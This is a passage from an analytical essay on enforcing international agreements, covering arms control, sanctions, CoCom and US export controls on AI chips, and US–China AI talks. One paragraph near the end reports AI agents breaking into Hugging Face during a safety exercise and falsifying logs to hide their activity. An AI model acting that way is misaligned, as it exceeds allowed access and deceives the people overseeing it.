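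Countries can pass laws against money laundering more easily than they can stop it, and nobody has a reliable measure of how much the lists have prevented. Members' own conduct is also uneven. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman wrote to thousands of firms around the world, posing as clients who wanted an anonymous company. Firms in tax havens, long the target of outside pressure, asked for proof of identity more often than firms in the United States did. The pressure also depends on how much a country relies on foreign banks. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years, but sanctions had already cut most of their ties to the banks that would have applied the pressure.

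## Detecting breaches, punishing them and preventing exit

A state that joins an agreement can still break it in secret. The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain. If cheating brings a gain of 10 and inspectors would detect it one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 40. If they would detect it four times in five, a penalty of 13 is enough. Detection also has to come early enough for the other parties to respond, which may be difficult with AI.

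Barrett treats compliance as the lesser problem, arguing that an agreement able to deter free-riders can also deter cheats. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, object that this holds only if states can observe each other's conduct perfectly and at no cost. In their model, members pay an independent body to carry out random checks and fine offenders. Suppose this costs each member 4 in the 100-state example, on top of the 10 it gives up by restraining itself. Four members can no longer cover their costs, so the smallest workable group has five. The world's total gain rises from 1,160 to 1,430, but each member's gain falls from 2 to 1.

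Mistakes by inspectors weaken deterrence in two ways. A missed breach makes cheating safer, and a false accusation makes compliance less rewarding, because an innocent state may be fined too. Suppose inspectors check each state one time in four, miss 30 percent of the breaches at the states they check, and wrongly accuse 10 percent of the innocent ones. The fine needed to deter a gain of 10 is then about 67, compared with 40 if inspectors made no mistakes. If the two error rates add up to 100 percent or more, no fine can deter cheating.

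The model also assumes that a state found in breach accepts its penalty, but a state can escape the penalty by leaving the agreement. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a party that missed its target was supposed to lose 1.3 tonnes from its next emissions quota for every tonne of excess. Canada was far above its target, and in December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which took effect before the penalty could apply. Making a penalty harsher than the consequences of leaving therefore adds no deterrence.

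The temptation to forgive weakens sanctions, just as it undermines threats in the repeated 100-state game. An embargo might cost the offender 40 and the punishing states 20 over four years. Both sides would gain by ending it early in return for a promise of better behaviour. If the offender expects this to happen after a year, it faces a penalty of only 10. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2.5, which is too little to deter it from cheating. The short-lived American sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests fit this pattern.

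### Punishment or help

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that this focus on punishment is misplaced. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then tend to follow the rules because weighing the pros and cons again each time takes effort. When a state falls short, the cause is often vague wording or a lack of money and trained staff. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so governments seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes would rather clarify the rules, help struggling states and make every state's conduct more visible. They add that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect.

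They admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and defend the idea that states tend to comply as a useful assumption. Good compliance may not mean much, however. In one of their own examples, the members of the international whaling convention kept fully within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

Downs and colleagues reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little. In their example, two countries each begin with tariffs of 100 percent. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each must threaten to abandon the deal for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to abandon it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so deeper treaties need harsher punishments.

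Their evidence from arms control supports the same conclusion. The first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, agreed in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The next agreement, in 1979, allowed them to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Trade commitments did become deeper, and enforcement became stronger too. Before 1995 a state could block a trade ruling against itself, but under the World Trade Organization, rulings took effect unless every member voted to reject them. This reform has since partly failed because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeal court has lacked the judges to hear cases, so a losing state can stall a case by appealing.

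Downs and colleagues also doubt that bad drafting or poverty explains the worst violations. In the 1920s and 1930s Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20 percent heavier than they announced, which is unlikely to have been an administrative error.

Both accounts describe real cases. Poor countries needed the Montreal Protocol's fund before they could comply, while a government that hides a weapons programme does not need technical assistance. The idea of an acceptable level of compliance suits pollution much better than a weakest-link risk.

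### When inspection is itself a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states usually cannot agree on as much inspection as they need to detect cheating. Inspectors who check a missile base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement.

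Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions. Suppose a state must face at least a 50 percent chance of detection before it will comply, and its rival's satellites provide 10 percent. Inspections can raise that chance, but every extra 10 percentage points give the rival a military advantage of 1, and the rival will attack if its advantage exceeds 3. Detection can safely reach only 40 percent, so the deal fails. If the inspectors used a method that gave the rival half as much advantage, detection could safely reach 70 percent.

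Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors needed access to both while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. That goes too far, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998 and some officials wanted it for other reasons.

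Inspection can also expose a country's military weakness. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspections of armed forces partly because Britain's stocks of war material were dangerously low. Britain had promised to help defend France and feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that detect breaches without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites at any time and in any place, but then realised that it could not accept such visits to its own factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned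 type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could report only whether a state is complying, but the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how hard it would be for states to trust such an inspector. States can instead limit their agreements to weapons that outsiders can count without permission, among which Coe and Vaynman include the battleships of the 1920s. Outsiders could count the ships, but their size was much harder to check. Research that Downs and colleagues cite found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

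### North Korea leaves

Any party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave.

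In 1993 North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

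The Security Council was slow to punish North Korea. The IAEA reported the country to the Council in February 2003, but China opposed any action. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It did not ban the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, until 2016 and 2017. Recorded exports then fell by more than 80 percent in a year, but by then North Korea had tested six devices.

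China and Russia had voted for all these sanctions, but in 2022 they vetoed further ones. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

The penalty was eventually severe, but in 2003 North Korea had little reason to expect it, and its leaders seem to have regarded the bomb as essential to their survival. Sanctions might have worked better if they had followed automatically from the announcement of withdrawal. Several governments have proposed a related rule requiring a state that leaves to return any nuclear equipment it acquired while it was a party to the treaty. That rule would be hard to enforce against a government willing to leave.

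### Force against Iran

Iran remains in the treaty and took part in its 2026 review conference. The dispute is over what it did as a member. In 2002 an opposition group exposed an undeclared enrichment plant in Iran, and in 2006 the Security Council began to impose sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and wider inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions.

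The agreement was designed to stop permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but doing so would bring the sanctions back.

The agreement failed instead because the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025. Russia and China could not veto the move, but they called it invalid and said they would not enforce the restored sanctions.

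In June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. The United States joined nine days later. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council had not authorised the strikes, and many international lawyers rejected Israel's claim of self-defence because Iran had not built a weapon. The Council had unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of a reactor in Iraq in 1981, but it did not condemn the 2025 strikes. The United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so.

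The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but made the rest of the programme harder to monitor. Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed the war, among other subjects, when they met in Shenzhen that November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that analysts did not expect the meeting to change the major disputes over Iran.

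Force may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, but nobody can confirm this while the uranium is missing. Other governments can also draw an uncomfortable comparison with North Korea, which built nuclear weapons without being bombed. Some draft AI treaties would also permit force against states that refuse to stop, which would raise the same questions about whether force is legal and whether it works.

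### Binding states that never signed

A treaty cannot bind an outside state without its consent, but the Security Council can bind any UN member because all members agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council used this power in April 2004, two months after A.Q. Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad. Resolution 1540 forbids all states to help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such activities, guard dangerous materials and control exports.

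These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan as much as to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan was on the Council at the time and could comfortably vote in favour because the resolution does not limit any government's own arsenal. The five permanent members would certainly veto a resolution that limited theirs. Several governments complained that fifteen states were making law for the rest of the world.

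The Council set up a committee to collect reports on what states have done, but set no penalties. Many countries still lack effective export controls, often because they have few trained officials. Chayes and Chayes recommend help for failures of this kind, and the committee mostly tries to match such states with others that can provide it.

### The naval treaties and their escalator clauses

An outside state can also destroy an agreement without breaking any rule, by making restraint too dangerous for the parties. This happened to the naval treaties that began in Washington in 1922. When the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, France and Italy refused to accept the same limits. Britain worried about what they might build, so the treaty included an *escalator clause*. If an outside state's new ships threatened a party's security,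 that party could tell the others how large an increase it needed and then exceed its limits. The others could increase their own fleets in proportion.

Such a clause lets a party respond to a threat without abandoning the whole treaty. But it also gives states that never accepted the limits control over them. If France built ten submarines and Britain built ten in response, Japan and the United States could also build more, although neither had much to fear from France.

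Japan finally brought the system down. It wanted the same limits as Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty expired two years later. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit was to rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937, and Japan did not.

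Rumours then spread that Japan was building much larger ships. The three governments asked about its plans in February 1938, and Japan refused to say. They invoked their escalator clause in March and raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June. Japan's *Yamato*, begun in November 1937, still exceeded this limit. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and Western navies did not learn its true size until late in the Second World War. Japan's obligations had expired before work on the ship started, although Downs and colleagues count it among the treaty violations. Once Japan had left, its former partners could no longer rely even on the treaty's requirement to exchange details of new ships.

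### China and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. China was never a party, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if it were.

From 2014 the United States also accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and gave Russia's alleged breach as the legal reason. NATO allies accepted the accusation, but President Trump had also cited China when he announced the plan to withdraw. The United States tested its own land-based cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, within range of southern China, and announced plans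 to station some in Germany.

The United States might have been able to manage either Russia's cheating or China's freedom from the treaty's limits alone. It spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and could have kept trying if it had not also wanted the banned missiles for Asia. The treaty was less useful to the United States because it did not bind China, so the United States had less reason to save it when Russia cheated. Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty under the same pressure from a neighbour that was not bound by it.

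### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes the treaty's decline. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump did not take up the offer, and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

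Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward". Russia answered that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but experts expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030.

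The growth of China's arsenal is a serious obstacle to any successor to New START. Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but this is harder for three if each fears that the other two will combine against it. If each insists on having as many warheads as the other two together, the only number that satisfies all three is zero. China's arsenal was one reason the treaty ended, but Trump also called it a bad deal that Russia was violating, and it had already lost much of its value without inspections or data exchanges.

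No treaty has replaced it, and no agreement currently caps the arsenal of the United States, Russia or China. At the Shenzhen summit, their leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a crisis communication channel. China still says that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will accept limits of its own.

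## Limits on AI chips agreed among supplier states

A *supplier coalition* is a group of states that control a scarce input and agree to deny it to others, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with reactors and fuel. Since 2022 the United States and a few allies have tried to do the same with advanced AI chips. The closest precedent for their effort is the Western embargo on technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

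### CoCom and its exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members were Japan and most of NATO. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty or any power of enforcement. Members agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, and each applied them through its own laws.

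American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid from the United States, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. A 1951 American law called for cutting off aid to countries that sold banned goods, though Washington never did so. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

A CoCom member that wanted to sell a banned item could request an exception for that sale, and any other member could block it. CoCom refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, yet its own firms made nearly half of all requests, probably because they led the world in computers. Companies had little reason to request what they expected CoCom to refuse, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the embargo was lax.

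A government could also override a CoCom refusal by citing its national interest, but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments with a difficult case did not ask for approval. For example, France sold metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union without consulting CoCom, which then refused to let an American company sell similar ones. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the National Academies, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same goods, stayed outside CoCom to protect their neutrality and cooperated unpredictably.

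### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure involved companies in two of its own member states. A spy ring in the US Navy had told the Soviet Union that noisy propellers made its submarines easy to detect. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how a Soviet trade organisation then arranged in 1981 to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, and the computers to control them from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. The machines could shape quieter propellers because they controlled nine axes of movement. The sellers told their governments that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad.

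Japanese officials did not question the licence application, and Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the deal until 1985. By one account, an employee of the trading firm that had arranged the sale exposed it after nobody would pay him to keep quiet. Japan had 34 export inspectors at the time and Norway had six, while the American licensing office had 488 officials.

A Pentagon official estimated that the sale advanced Soviet propeller technology by seven to ten years and would cost the United States $25 to $30 billion to counter. Japan disputed the damage, and Soviet engineers had made advances of their own. Both governments punished the companies and tightened their laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reports that CoCom's members then agreed to stricter controls at a meeting the United States had urgently requested.

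### What the embargo delayed

Nobody has a precise figure for how far CoCom set the Soviet Union back. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite Philip Hanson's conclusion that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. They also cite the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls, who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The CIA soon found that the Soviet Union was catching up in military electronics faster than expected.

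The Soviet economy was probably a bigger obstacle than the embargo. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* gives the example of photocopiers. Years after Xerox sold 4,000 of them to the Soviet Union, a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work less well against China, whose companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using and improving foreign technology.

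They also warn that export controls tend to spread. In the late 1970s, for instance, American officials moved from restricting products to restricting the know-how behind them. CoCom's list, however, grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War, then shrank to 149 by 1976, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. These counts are a crude measure, because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole field.

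CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia. It is not directed at any particular country, and each government decides for itself which exports to allow. The United States therefore built its export controls on China outside the arrangement.

### The first chip rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip rule covered only products that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on these chips.

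The department closed this gap a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new rule replaced the test of connection speed with one for *performance density*, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same result. Officials would normally refuse licences for China and approve them for most other countries. The rule also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and chips made abroad with American technology. To stop resale, the department extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

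The American equipment rules depended on cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms could otherwise have replaced American suppliers. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began restricting more of ASML's lithography machines in September.

The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, though ASML was also clearing a backlog of orders. Maintenance was another gap, because American rules barred American engineers from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants while Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep servicing machines their companies had already sold. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls,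 says the Netherlands and Japan entered the dispute unwillingly and resisted such limits on their own citizens. The second Trump administration was still negotiating with them over maintenance in 2025.

### Three tiers for the rest of the world

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which extended chip controls to almost every country.

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
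|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan | No cap |
| About 120 other countries | India, Israel, Poland, the United Arab Emirates | Basic cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each for 2025–2027 |
| About two dozen states | China, Russia, Iran | Barred |

This combined a status exemption for close partners with a quantity limit for most of the world. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents did not count towards the cap, and companies that met security conditions could build much larger data centres. The caps would have made it harder for China to obtain chips through third countries, but they also put Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in a lower class than their allies.

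The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. Since the Commerce Department never enforced it, nobody knows whether the caps would have worked.

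Bilateral deals replaced it. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. American companies operating there would get four-fifths and the Emirati firm G42 the rest. G42's annual share alone would have been twice the country's basic cap for three years. Chavez found that the two governments had still not settled the detailed security terms by October 2025.

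### Licences for China

The United States also began to allow sales to China of chips it had previously denied. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. By August it had reversed that decision, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts that chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best.

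In January 2026, the Commerce Department set terms for selling H200 chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main ones. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and military use remained forbidden. An outside laboratory had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States.

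By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies linked to China, according to a congressional committee report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 has about the same computing capacity as an H100, so China, which the Diffusion rule had barred, received licences for over 17 times the basic cap for a country like Poland.

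Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in mid-May that none of those chips had been delivered, partly because Beijing had discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. But about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without explaining why.

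### Renting chips in other countries

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously said its export rules did not cover the sale of computing time, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home.

On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already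 installed abroad if their use changes. The new rule also formally repeals the Diffusion rule.

The rule now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American companies there are exempt if they report monthly. Systems that recommend products or posts are also exempt, and data centres already serving restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

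The quantity exemption allows substantial AI development. At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months. A company could also run separate projects at several data centres, as long as the sites were not linked.

WilmerHale questions whether existing law lets the department regulate computing services at all, because the department had supported a bill to give it that power. China has promised countermeasures.

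### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a formal coalition of AI suppliers. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands took part in the launch but did not sign the declaration at the time.

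The declaration's signatories say they will work together on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. They also promise to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding. It contains no common list of banned exports, no vote on exceptions and no penalty for selling to China, and it does not limit the AI systems that signatories may build. It is therefore looser than CoCom, which at least had a shared list.

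### How much computing power China still gets

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports and had to allow for unreported smuggling.

Prosecutions confirm that chips are smuggled but give little indication of how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

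Legal channels may have mattered more than smuggling. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024, and the licences granted by May 2026 covered six times the median smuggling estimate. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that other customers would buy the chips. Both could be right. The forecast suggests that Chinese companies were renting chips on a very large scale.

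China also makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than two million of the main components for its AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of the controls.

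The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 percent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of such systems, and Chinese owners may have become more secretive. Epoch AI counts chips by location, so a Malaysian data centre rented by a Chinese company does not count towards China's share.

### Leaky controls or a spur to Chinese industry

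Supporters think the controls work where governments enforce them and fail mainly through loopholes. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been his problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." She argues that DeepSeek's success does not show that chips no longer matter. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so a follower can match an older model with less computing than it originally took, but advancing the frontier still takes more and more chips.

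Critics reply that the controls have given China a reason to replace American suppliers. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Huawei recovered, with its own operating system, from sanctions that commentators had called a "lethal blow". The Cairo Review also blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to chip companies and their suppliers, and for Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Egan, who shares part of this concern, warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without the United States.

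China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls, and set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. But the controls gave Huawei customers who could no longer count on Nvidia. The controls may cause a shortage in China now and a stronger Chinese industry later, in which case their value depends on when the delay is needed. Five years of shortage would matter much more to someone who expects dangerous AI within five years than to someone who expects it in twenty.

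The November rule could help to test the two views. If Chinese chips are good enough, developers that lose rented capacity abroad should be able to train about as much as before. Otherwise, they should cut back, pay more for smuggled chips or press Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong. Analysts could also check how much Chinese chip output depends on foreign components and machines bought before the controls. If output fell as those stocks ran out, it would mean China had not yet replaced its foreign suppliers.

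It is harder to test whether the controls make agreement with China more difficult. The Cairo Review argues that they have blocked progress on a global framework for AI safety, which cannot work without China. They have surely increased distrust, but an embargo does not by itself rule out an agreement with its target. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, the year the Toshiba scandal became public, while CoCom's embargo was still in force.

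### Denying a rival and limiting a shared risk

The chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. They do not limit the size of the models American companies may train, so they reduce a shared risk only if the danger comes mainly from China's projects or if a longer lead makes American developers more careful.

Suppose five projects in supplier states and two in China each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 52 percent. Stopping both Chinese projects would lower it to 41 percent. But if the contest led the other five to take more risks, raising each one's chance to about 14 percent, the benefit would disappear.

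The Montreal Protocol's trade ban, by contrast, backed limits that its own members had accepted, and outside states could avoid the ban by following those limits. The January 2026 licences required security checks and a promise of no military use from Chinese buyers, but did not require China to limit the training of advanced AI. A supplier coalition could offer chips in return for such a limit, but its members would have to accept one too to contain the shared risk.

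## Proposed AI agreements and the states outside them

No international agreement limits how much computing power developers may use to train AI. In September 2026, the United States and China opened a dialogue on AI risks, and leaders from 20 other countries signed a joint call for safety testing and common standards. The dialogue includes no other states, and neither the United States nor China signed the call.

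### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

According to China's commerce ministry in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead a dialogue as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, and they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The first session of the dialogue took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September.

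*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that greatly exceed human ability.

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents like these had entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing might have mistaken an accident for an attack. A quick explanation through the incident channel could have prevented retaliation.

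Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the two governments' channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Even then, a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the channel would work best where the other side could check that account.

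Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

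UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the dialogue's next session to 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after Shenzhen he argued American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

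### The call for control of frontier models

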